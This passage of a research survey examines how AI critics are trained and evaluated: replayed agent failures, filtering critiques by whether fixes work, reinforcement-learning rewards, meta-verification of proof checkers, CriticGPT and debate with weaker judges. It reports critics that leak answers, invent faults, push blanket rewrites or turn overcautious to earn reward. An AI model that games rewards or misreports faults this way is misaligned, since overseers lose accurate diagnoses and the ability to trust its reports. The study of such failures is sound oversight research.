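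On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). No difference between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time, but the same failures had recovered only 3.5% of the time when the agent restarted from its first irreversible action, such as a refund. The baseline therefore has to come from the same step as well as the same task.

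If DoVer's agents had a 27.7% chance of success on each rerun without any useful edit, about 19% of worthless hypotheses would count as validated, close to the 21% of hypotheses that actually were. But Canale and Soulis also cite a dataset in which unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures, and at that rate only about 1.4% of worthless hypotheses would count as validated. Without unedited reruns of the same failures, nobody can tell which success rate is closer to that of DoVer's agents.

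ReplayRCA rewards an effective action even if the explanation for it is wrong. The model writes a short diagnosis, but the agent never sees it and it does not affect the score. In one failed run, the agent's email to a customer was missing or incomplete. A model can write the right email without understanding why the agent got it wrong. Nine of the 13 models proposed a new email, and for each of them at least four of the five continuations succeeded.

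These experiments also depend on restoring the earlier state exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing two restored copies can still show what an edit does, but perhaps not in the situation where the original agent failed. Canale and Soulis guard against this by checking, before they intervene, that every recorded observation recurs.

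Some interventions are never actually run. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that reruns programs and school mathematics problems after a repair. For web-browsing tasks, however, a language model predicts whether the repair would have worked, so the result is another judgement rather than an experimental test.

### Failures with several sufficient fixes

Two of the Claude models repaired the run with the faulty email differently, by making the agent look up an order nine steps earlier. Three of the five continuations succeeded, compared with none of five after the original action. Canale and Soulis also describe a simpler case, in which an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund amount would work. Under the definition in Who&When, only the mistake at step 5 is the decisive error,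 while ReplayRCA gives credit for either repair. Looking for the earliest mistake makes sense if the goal is to prevent similar failures, but a critic that identifies the incorrect refund has still found a real error.

Different fixes can also reflect the same diagnosis. In the running example, a programmer could extend the range on line 3, or leave the loop alone and compare the last number with `best` afterwards. Both repairs work because the old program never checked the last number. A score based only on line numbers would treat them as two diagnoses.

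Suppose instead that a run contains two separate mistakes, A and B. Trying every combination of repairs shows how they are related.

| Repairs | If either repair is enough | If both are necessary | If only A matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| B | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| A and B | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Repairing a mistake on its own and undoing that repair after every mistake has been fixed can give opposite answers about whether the mistake mattered. When a run has two mistakes and repairing either is enough, each repair works alone, which suggests that both mistakes mattered. But if someone makes both repairs and then undoes one, the run still succeeds, which suggests that neither mistake mattered. When both repairs are necessary, making only one achieves nothing, while undoing either one brings the failure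 back.

Requiring one fix to resolve the whole failure is unfair to a critic that correctly diagnoses one of two faults. No model could repair five of the 62 failures in ReplayRCA, and Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes. Nerve blocks have the same limitation. Schütz and colleagues numbed only one level of the spine, but nearly three-quarters of their patients had worn facet joints at more than one level. If a patient's pain came from two levels, the injection might not have relieved it enough to count as a positive result, even though the diagnosis was partly right.

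*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides responsibility among interacting steps with Shapley values, a method from game theory. Applied to repairs, the method would average what each repair adds across every possible order of making them. Two repairs would each get half the credit whether either one alone is enough or both are necessary. That split is reasonable, but a developer who sees only the shares can't tell whether to make one repair or both.

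A fairer rule would count a diagnosis as correct if adding its repair to some combination of the other repairs turns failure into success. A and B both meet this condition in the first two cases, and B fails it when only A matters. Applying the rule in full takes many tests, since ten suspected mistakes give 1,024 combinations of repairs.

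## Training critics on fixes that worked

Testing a single diagnosis properly can take dozens of runs, and training a critic takes thousands of critiques. Developers therefore often judge a critique by whether the revision passed its check, which takes fewer runs. One way to use this result is filtering, where a model writes many critiques, the developer keeps those whose revisions passed, and the critic learns to imitate them. Another is reinforcement learning, where the critic writes new critiques during training and each earns a reward that depends on its revision. Training then makes the better-rewarded kinds of critique more likely.

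### How many of the kept critiques are wrong

Suppose a model writes 10,000 critiques of wrong answers, and 40% of the critiques diagnose the error correctly. Fixes work 60% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 30% of the time after an incorrect one. Then 2,400 of the 4,000 critiques with a correct diagnosis lead to a working fix, and so do 1,800 of the 6,000 with an incorrect one. If the developer keeps only the critiques that led to working fixes, 1,800 of the 4,200 kept (43%) have an incorrect diagnosis.

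The purity of the filtered dataset is the share of kept critiques whose diagnosis is right. If *p* is that share before filtering, and *a* and *b* are again the chances that a fix works after a right and a wrong diagnosis, then

$$\text{purity} = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

Purity here is 57%, up from 40% before filtering, but the filter also discarded 1,600 right critiques. Writing more critiques wouldn't raise the purity. Filtering 100,000 would leave 42,000, and 43% of those would still be wrong. Starting from the same 40%, a purity of 90% would require *a* to be 13.5 times *b*. If *a* stayed at 60%, fixes could work after only 4.4% of wrong diagnoses.

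Filtering also favours easy tasks. Suppose half of the 10,000 critiques are about easy tasks and half are about hard ones, and 40% of each half are right. On easy tasks, fixes work 90% of the time after a right diagnosis and 55% after a wrong one. On hard tasks, the rates are 30% and 5%. The totals are the same as before, but the filter keeps 3,450 critiques about easy tasks and only 750 about hard ones.

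| Tasks | Right critiques kept, of 2,000 | Wrong critiques kept, of 3,000 | Share of kept critiques that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,800 | 1,650 | 48% |
| Hard | 600 | 150 | 20% |

Easy tasks supply 82% of the kept critiques, although a pass on an easy task is much weaker evidence for the diagnosis.

Critiques that leak the answer have a similar advantage. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 wrong critiques contain a correct solution, and their fixes work 80% of the time, versus 20% for the other 5,000. The filter still keeps 1,800 wrong critiques, but 800 of them leak the answer. If the critic learns to reproduce this mixture and the developer filters its output again, the proportions change as follows.

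| Stage | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis, answer leaked | Wrong diagnosis, no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| After one round | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| After two | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| After three | 61% | 36% | 3% |
| After four | 55% | 44% | 1% |

Purity rises for two rounds and then falls. The ordinary wrong critiques soon disappear, but the leaks succeed more often than the right diagnoses and gradually replace them. The table leaves out any other changes in the critic, so it shows only the direction of filtering's effect.

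### Critiques written with a solution in view

Tang and colleagues used filtering in SCRIT, their method of training a critic on its own output. They started with about 665,000 solutions to mathematics problems, half of them right, written by seven models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then wrote a critique of each solution in four steps:

1. It analysed a correct reference solution, noting the main ideas and likely mistakes.
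2. It checked the other solution step by step and stopped at the first error.
3. It gave a verdict on the solution and, if it found an error, the number of the first wrong step.
4. It wrote a corrected solution, starting from that step.

Without the reference solution, the model often approved wrong solutions. Seeing the reference improved its critiques, but it also gave the model the answer. In some critiques, the model approved every intermediate step and then rejected the last one because the final answer didn't match the reference.

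The filter was supposed to remove these. The same model checked each correction without the reference, and Tang and colleagues kept the critique only if the model found no errors. About 342,000 critiques (51%) survived. This check seems rather weak, because the model had earlier approved wrong solutions when it judged them without a reference. The team then trained the model on about 170,000 of the surviving critiques. The training inputs included only the problem and the solution, so the model had to learn to criticise without a reference.

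The filter favoured easy problems. It kept 91.8% of the critiques on GSM8K, a set of school problems, but only 27.1% of those on olympiad problems. If it had started with equal numbers of each, 77% of the critiques it kept would have been about school problems.

It is less clear that this did any harm. Problems on which the seven models gave few different answers tend to be easier. When Tang and colleagues chose such problems in a smaller experiment with 10,000 critiques, the critic's score for finding and correcting the first wrong step rose from 40.2 to 42.3. Choosing problems with many different answers lowered it to 38.1. Perhaps the model's diagnoses are more often right on easy problems to begin with. The example above ignored this possibility by assuming that 40% were right in both halves.

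Training without the filter lowered the same score from 40.2 to 37.2, so the filter was probably worth using. But the score requires a working correction as well as the right step, so some of the three-point difference may come from better corrections rather than better diagnoses. The full method raised the average score from 37.8 to 45.0 on solutions where people had marked the first wrong step.

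Tang and colleagues also tried having a model plant errors in correct solutions, so the true diagnosis was known in advance. But the planted errors were simple and repetitive. With 170,000 training examples, critics trained this way reached the right answer 49.0% of the time when criticising and correcting solutions, compared with 58.3% for SCRIT.

### Program tests as the reward

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to critique programs, rewarding it when the revised program passed the tests. They call this reward a proxy because it is hard to measure directly how helpful a critique is. Their method, CTRL, has two stages.

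In the first, a model writes critiques using a hint based on test results. If the program passed, the hint is to praise it briefly. If it failed some tests, the hint contains the error message and the details of the failed test. If it failed every test, the hint is to suggest starting from scratch. The critic then learns to write the same critiques without seeing the hints.

In the second stage, the critic writes a group of critiques of the same program, and a fixed reviser makes one revision from each. A revision that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and any other revision earns 0. If *R* is the reward for one critique, *μ* the group's average reward and *σ* its standard deviation, training strengthens or weakens that critique in proportion to

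$$A = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two critiques in a group of eight lead to a pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is 1.7 for those two and −0.6 for the other six. If all eight lead to a pass, *A* is 0 for all of them, so the critic learns nothing from that program.

Comparing each critique with its group's average removes one fault of filtering, because very easy programs no longer dominate the training. It also cancels any benefit that all the critiques share, such as prompting the reviser to look again, so the group average works a little like the success rate with a sham critique. But the remaining differences within a group need not come from the diagnosis. In the example with leaks, the average success rate before training was 42%. Critiques with the right diagnosis were 18 percentage points above that average, and critiques that leaked the answer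 were 38 points above it, so training would favour the leaks more strongly.

The critic and the reviser were both based on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The table gives the results on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, as shares of all problems.

| Critic | Solved after one revision | Wrong program became right | Right program became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
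| None, no revision | 7.88% | | |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After the first stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

With five rounds of criticism and revision, the trained critic raised the share of problems solved to 16.24%, compared with 9.21% for the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning therefore made the critic considerably more useful, but it hardly changed how well the critic could tell right programs from wrong ones. The critic's score for telling them apart rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the first stage of training, when the hints revealed the test results, and only to 69.1 in the second, which used reinforcement learning.

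Programs revised with the trained critic's feedback were also less like the originals. Average code similarity fell from 0.48 with the untrained critic to 0.31. Xie and colleagues think the trained critic is more willing to recommend major structural changes when a program needs them. It may instead have learned that asking for a rewrite often works, whatever is wrong with the program. Pass rates and verdicts can't distinguish these explanations, because neither depends on the faults that the critique names.

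### Preferences in place of an answer key

Many tasks, such as summarising an article, have no tests or reference answers. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model's preferences instead. In its method, RCO, a critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the model that gave the answer writes five revisions from each critique. A judge model compares each revision with the original answer twice, with the order swapped to cancel any preference for whichever comes first. Each comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. A critique's utility is the average of its ten scores.

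RCO trains the critic to change the probability of each critique according to its utility *U*:

$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{U/\beta}$$

The constant *β* controls the strength of the change. If *β* were 0.1, training would multiply the probability of a critique with a utility of 0.8, relative to one with a utility of 0.6, by *e*², or about 7.4. The training never assesses the critique itself.

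A revision can easily beat the original answer without any critique. When the answering models revised their own answers without a critic, the revisions had a utility of 72.6% in GPT-4's comparisons. With LLaMA-3-8B as the critic, utility was 75.8% before RCO training and 84.3% after it. The training helped, but the trained critic's score was only about 12 points higher than what the models achieved by revising alone.

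The judge is also a weaker check than a set of tests. Like the one in the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, it may miss good corrections. A critic trained on such preferences may learn to recommend changes the judge tends to choose, even if they don't remove an error.

### Overcautious and overaggressive critics

Xi, Huang and colleagues found in *Critique-RL* (October 2025) that rewards based only on the fix can also produce critics with bad habits. They trained small models to critique mathematics solutions, using three rewards that depend on whether the original and revised answers are right.

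| Original and revised answer | Revision is right | Change in correctness | Extra reward for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rewards produced overcautious critics that encouraged the reviser to leave its answers alone. As a result, it spoiled fewer right answers but didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. The third reward produced an overaggressive critic. With it, the reviser corrected more wrong answers but spoiled no fewer right ones. Final accuracy was disappointing in all three cases.

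Xi and colleagues traced both habits to the same weakness. During training, each critic became better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind. They suggest this happened because the rewards depended only on the reviser's answers, not directly on the critic's verdict.

The first two rewards behaved alike because, for any given answer, they differ only by a constant and so favour the same critiques. The second equals the first minus the correctness of the original answer, which is fixed before the critic writes anything.

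The third reward changes the stakes. Suppose that after a complaint the reviser corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 30% of right ones, and that after approval it changes nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the original answer is wrong. Under the first reward, complaining is worthwhile if

$$0.3q > 0.3(1-q), \qquad \text{so } q > 50\%$$

Under the third, spoiling a right answer costs only 0.2 instead of 1, so complaining is worthwhile if

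$$0.3q > 0.2 \times 0.3(1-q), \qquad \text{so } q > 17\%$$

Xi and colleagues ran this experiment on GSM8K, where the smaller of their models gets about 34% of the answers wrong. A critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would score highest by approving everything under the first reward and criticizing everything under the third. The 30% rates are invented, but the calculation shows how the same weakness can lead to opposite behavior under different rewards.

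Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. The first involves no revision, and the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 1 for a correct revision and 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The penalty helps the critic keep judging answers accurately while it learns to give more useful advice.

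The table gives averages over three sets of math problems for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The row for a reward based on the fix alone gives the results of CTRL's method, which Xi and colleagues applied to these models.

| Training | Accuracy after revision, 3 billion | Correct verdicts, 3 billion | Accuracy after revision, 7 billion | Correct verdicts, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
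| No critic | 51.0% | | 61.6% | |
| Imitating a fixed set of critiques | 53.3% | 68.3% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| Repeated filtering by the fix | 55.6% | 69.3% | 64.2% | 74.3% |
| Reward for the fix alone | 56.8% | 69.4% | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Critique-RL | 60.4% | 80.1% | 70.6% | 84.6% |

Both stages improved the smaller model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy was 48.6% with both stages, 47.6% without the first and 45.9% without the second. Removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered accuracy to 47.3% and the share of correct verdicts from 82.8% to 77.7%. The larger critic also improved results by an average of 5.7 points on two sets of problems it had not trained on.

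These gains don't come only from giving the model another attempt. On MATH, Xi and colleagues compared two ways of producing answers for a majority vote. One used rounds of answering, criticising and revising, and the other used three times as many independent answers. They found the rounds with critiques more efficient.

However, Critique-RL corrects the critics' verdicts but not their diagnoses of what is wrong. The critics judge every step of a solution, but the reward and the reported scores use only their verdict on the whole answer. In the running example, the false critique of line 4 would earn the full reward in both stages because it correctly calls the program wrong and leads to a working revision.

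### A bonus for useful rejections

A critique can give the correct verdict and still not help fix the answer. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained critics to imitate about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, after removing those with wrong verdicts. For a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the share of correct verdicts on AIME25, a set of competition problems, from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. They found that the critics often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning, and that much of their advice was vague or only restated the problem.

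The verdict figure may also overstate the critic's skill. The model being criticised got only 14.4% of these problems right, so if the test used ordinary samples of its answers, a critic that rejected every answer would have been correct about 86% of the time.

RefCritic therefore rewards both the verdict and the fix, but it rewards the fix only when the critic has correctly rejected a wrong answer. The reviser makes eight revisions from each such critique.

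| Original answer | Critic approves | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 + the share of revisions that are right |

Under this reward, a mistaken complaint about a right answer earns nothing, even if the revision is also right. This removes the kind of false credit seen in Farrag's experiment. A correct critique still earns 1 if the reviser can't carry it out. But a critique that rejects a wrong answer for a false reason can earn up to 2.

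The team trained the critic for 600 steps with a reward for correct verdicts alone, then for 300 steps with an added reward for successful fixes. On AIME25, accuracy after revision rose from 15.0% after imitation to 21.2%. With the verdict reward alone for all 900 steps, it reached 19.6%, so most of the improvement came from that reward. Rewarding successful fixes added 1.6 points on AIME25, and 1.3 and 2.1 points on two other sets of problems. Better verdicts can raise accuracy even if the explanations stay the same, because the reviser then retries more of its wrong answers and keeps more of its right ones.

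RefCritic provides the best evidence that this kind of training can also improve diagnoses. On ProcessBench, the score for finding the first wrong step rose from 49.7 to 68.0 for the critic based on Qwen2.5 and from 68.8 to 77.1 for one based on a reasoning model, although neither was trained on labeled steps. Looking for the actual error is a good way to earn both rewards, and may be the easiest on hard problems, where lucky fixes are rare. But these scores compare fully trained critics with untrained ones, so they don't show how much the reward for fixes contributed. They also measure only whether the critic located the error, not whether it explained the error correctly.

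### Right scores with invented faults

A critic can invent faults if neither the fix nor the verdict depends on them. Shao, Luo and colleagues encountered this problem while training a model to check mathematical proofs (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, November 2025). They rewarded this verifier for matching mathematicians' scores rather than for critiques that led to working fixes. The mathematicians had given each proof a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier listed the faults it found and gave its own score. If it used the right format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.

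A verifier could therefore object to a valid step in a flawed proof, give the proof 0 and receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues recognised this as a critical weakness and added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians graded a sample of the verifier's reports on whether the listed faults existed and whether they justified the score. The team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to give the same grades. The verifier's reward then became

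$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms are multiplied, a report that gives the right score but earns a meta-verification grade of 0 now receives no credit. If the terms were added, it would still receive partial credit.

The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. A developer who tracked only the accuracy of the scores would have missed the improvement. The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also graded the reports, so some of the increase may come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

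Shao and colleagues applied the same principle to the model that writes the proofs, basing 24% of its reward on how it assesses its own proof. A worthless proof earns nothing if the model claims it is perfect, but earns 0.24 if the model gives it 0 and lists the real faults. Unlike the rewards for successful fixes, this rewards a correct diagnosis even when no fix follows.

The second check is expensive to set up because it depends on expert grades. Shao and colleagues found that checking whether a reported fault exists is easier than finding one. In their last two rounds of training, they labelled new proofs automatically. The verifier examined each proof many times, and meta-verification removed reports of faults that it could not confirm.

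### New, inherited and repeated errors

Requiring a reported fault to be real still leaves open what counts as real. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, the October 2026 paper in which a larger teacher lists a student model's errors, sorts each claimed error into one of four groups. Suppose a student must compute 12 × 3 + 4 and writes 12 × 3 = 38, then 38 + 4 = 42, and then gives 42 as the answer.

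| Label | Meaning | What the teacher would have to flag in the example |
|---|---|---|
| New error | The step is wrong in itself | 12 × 3 = 38 |
| Propagated | The reasoning is valid but uses an earlier wrong result | 38 + 4 = 42 |
| Restatement | The step only repeats an earlier wrong result | The answer is 42 |
| Not an error | The step is correct | Any correct step |

The 73% to 81% of listed errors reported earlier as real include all of the first three groups. With a smaller student, the share was 77% to 84%. The paper gives no separate figures for the three groups, so the share of claims that named the source of a mistake could be much lower. A teacher that only pointed to the last line of every wrong solution would score 100% without explaining anything. The figures also don't show how many errors the teacher missed.

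These distinctions matter more here than in the other methods, because the training does not require the student's rewrite to succeed. The student rewrites its solution after seeing the critique, and the teacher, which also sees the critique, rates each token of the rewrite. The student then learns from these ratings without seeing the critique. In a test at 132 points where a student had gone wrong, the teacher rated a correction on average 0.24 per token higher than a continuation of the error without the critique, and 1.47 higher with it. So the critique strongly affects what the student learns. If it objects to a correct step, the teacher may well give high ratings to a needless change. The paper doesn't separate the effects of true and false critiques on the student.

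The labels could also help train better critics. A developer could give a critic full credit only for finding a new error, and less for pointing out the error's consequences.

### Auditing a filtered dataset

None of the results above show, for the same critiques, both whether the diagnosis was right and whether the fix worked. Verdict accuracy and pass rates don't measure the diagnosis, ProcessBench scores measure only whether the critic located the error, and the meta-verification grades come from a method that doesn't use fixes. The purity of a dataset filtered by its fixes is therefore unknown, as are *a* and *b* for the critics that produced it.

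A developer could estimate *a* and *b* with a fairly small audit. In the example with 10,000 critiques, experts could grade 200 of the 4,200 kept critiques and 200 of the 5,800 discarded ones. They would find about 114 right diagnoses in the first sample and 55 in the second. Scaled up, that is about 2,400 right diagnoses among the kept critiques and 1,600 among the discarded ones, so *a* is about 60%. The same calculation for the wrong diagnoses gives a *b* of about 30%. With samples of this size, the 95% margin of error on the purity would be about 7 percentage points.

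Reinforcement learning keeps changing the critic, so the developer would have to repeat the audit. If the pass rate rises during training while the share of correct diagnoses stays flat, the critic is learning to raise the pass rate in other ways, such as leaking answers or asking for rewrites.

### When only the repair matters

A defender of these methods can reply that a critic doesn't always need to be right about the error. If its only job is to help a model produce working programs, the tests are good, and nobody reads the critiques, then a false critique that leads to a working fix does no harm. Rewarding the fix is then the right choice, because the developer wants working programs.

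Rewarding a critic for something other than better revisions can make it less useful. Yu, Xiang and their colleagues trained another set of critics on a judge model's direct preferences between critiques, without using the revisions. For LLaMA-3-8B, this training lowered critique utility from 75.8% to 72.9%, whereas RCO raised it to 84.3%. The preferred critiques were presumably better in some respect, but not in a way that helped the answering models. Similarly, in RefCritic's first experiment, verdicts improved but revisions hardly did.

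I find this defence convincing for a critic that works only inside an automatic repair system. But even there, the critic should be judged by how much it improves on a plain retry.

The critic's usefulness also depends on the reviser it trained with. Xie and colleagues trained their critic with Qwen2.5-Coder as the reviser and then paired it with GPT-4o. On CodeContests, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's share of solved problems from 20.6% to 23.0%, while the untrained critic lowered it slightly. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent programming problems, GPT-4o solved 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with the untrained one.

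## Critics for work that overseers cannot check

CTRL, Critique-RL and RefCritic trained their critics on problems that a computer could check. Overseers most need help with work that cannot be checked this way, such as a research plan, a long report, or a change to a large program whose tests cover only part of it. Nobody can tell whether a revision of such work is right, so someone has to read the critique and decide whether to believe it.

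### What each reader of a critique needs

A reviser needs a better answer, a judge needs to know whether the answer is wrong, and an investigator needs to know why it is wrong. In the running example, the false critique that blames the `>` on line 4 is much more useful to some of these readers than to others.

| Reader | What the reader needs | Is the false critique good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviser | A working program | Yes, if it prompts a rewrite of the loop |
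| Judge | A correct verdict on the program | Only if the judge takes the critic's word for it |
| Investigator | The actual fault | No |

A judge who trusts the critic will rightly reject the program. A more careful judge will try a list with a tie, such as 4, 9, 9, 2, see that the program correctly returns 9, and conclude that the critic was wrong. That judge may approve the faulty program. If the critic had blamed the range in line 3, the careful judge could have run the list 3, 5, 9 and seen the program return 5.

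An investigator wants to use the explanation elsewhere, for example to find the same mistake in other programs. An investigator who believed the false critique would search for `>` signs and miss the faulty ranges.

Critics are often trained only to judge. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model that assesses the work of coding agents. During reinforcement learning, it earns 1 if its yes-or-no verdict matches the test results and −1 otherwise. Its reasons don't affect the reward. Shao and colleagues added a second check to fix the same weakness.

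### CriticGPT and planted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic for OpenAI without using fixes. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors could consult an existing critic and tried to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

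Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it named the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs, and how good it was overall. A reward model was trained to predict the overall ratings, and the critic, CriticGPT, was trained to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

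This process has no reviser, so a critique can't earn credit for a lucky rewrite. But the reward was the critique's predicted overall rating, not just whether it named the bug, so a persuasive style could still have raised it.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more than they did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and expect that some people could outperform the models. For naturally occurring bugs that a contractor had already caught, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

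Critics that found more real bugs also invented more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest total of predicted rating and a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but contained more false or trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented bugs. The team did not know which balance would be best for training other models.

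One of their examples has both kinds of comment. A program was supposed to open only files in a folder called `/safedir`, and it checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objected that a similarly named folder would pass this check, as `/safedir-old` would. It also complained that the program opened files only for reading, which was not really a fault because nobody had asked for anything else.

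### What planted bugs can stand in for

Raters agreed more often about critiques when they had a description of the bug. Knowing the bug in advance also seems to have helped with training, because critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, even at finding natural bugs.

The planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than the natural ones in the comparison set. Before the team added the search for longer critiques, CriticGPT had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The programs were also short, and the team did not study faults spread across many lines. People can only plant errors they know how to make, so a high score doesn't show that a critic will find unfamiliar kinds of mistakes in work beyond its overseers' abilities.

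Two other experiments came closer to testing whether critiques help a judge. In one, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors reviewed flawless-rated answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

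The critic probably found real problems, but the comparison is biased in its favour. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had objected to, while the 6% comes from a separate review that didn't select answers this way. The contractors who saw a critique may also have been persuaded by it when it was wrong, and there was no answer key to check it against.

The other experiment did have an answer key. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running any code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed its tests. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. The team suspects this was because they had sampled many solutions to each problem to find one that passed, but only one critique of each solution.

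### When a comment is worth a reader's time

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI later put into use. CriticGPT had worked on simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. The newer reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs, which helped it find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Its developers accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer mistaken comments, because people stop using a noisy tool. They want comments that maximise

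$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verify}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, a false alarm wastes 10, and checking any comment takes another 5. A comment is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If checking takes 50 minutes, the threshold rises to 86%. A critic therefore has to be right much more often when the work is hard to check than when readers can quickly run a test.

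The same reasoning explains why OpenAI uses different models to supply training rewards and to review code. During training, many false alarms are acceptable because no person has to read them, and the verifier may have the exact task requirements. A model reviewing real code often has to infer what the programmer intended.

### Debate with a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) directly tested whether a critic helps a judge reach the right verdict. A strong model, the proposer, answers a problem and argues for its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and gives reasons. Neither is assigned a position to defend. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge hears only from the proposer.

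The team used 976 competition programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from examples and produce a grid. All had hidden answers, so the team could score the judges. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Proposer and critic, judge | Problems | Gain from debate, in points | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking, without and with the critic | Critic's objections that were to right answers |
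|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99%, 98% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% | 33% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing.

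Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings is a small sample. A further test is evidence that the skill gap matters. When the team replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion one, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger model was a better judge on its own. A simpler prompt for the original judge also reduced the gain, to 7.3 points.

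The advice to measure the gap between critic and judge before relying on debate is good for programs. But the measurement requires answers that someone already knows to be right or wrong, and overseers of open-ended work usually don't have them.

### Misread and invented faults

In one successful debate, the task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes, *n*, and a given total for the sizes of its branches. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge approved it after tracing a few easy cases. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, so with three nodes the program would wrongly accept a total of 3 or 4. The judge worked this out for itself, tried a new case and rejected the program.

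Other critics objected to correct answers. On one puzzle, the critic worked out the right rule and predicted the same row of numbers as the proposer. It then misread a 6 in the proposer's row as a 7 and rejected the answer for using an illegal colour. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated its claim. On a programming problem, a critic traced correct code by hand, skipped a step that reduces a counter, and reported that the program would print −1 instead of 3. It repeated the trace even after the proposer pointed out the missing step.

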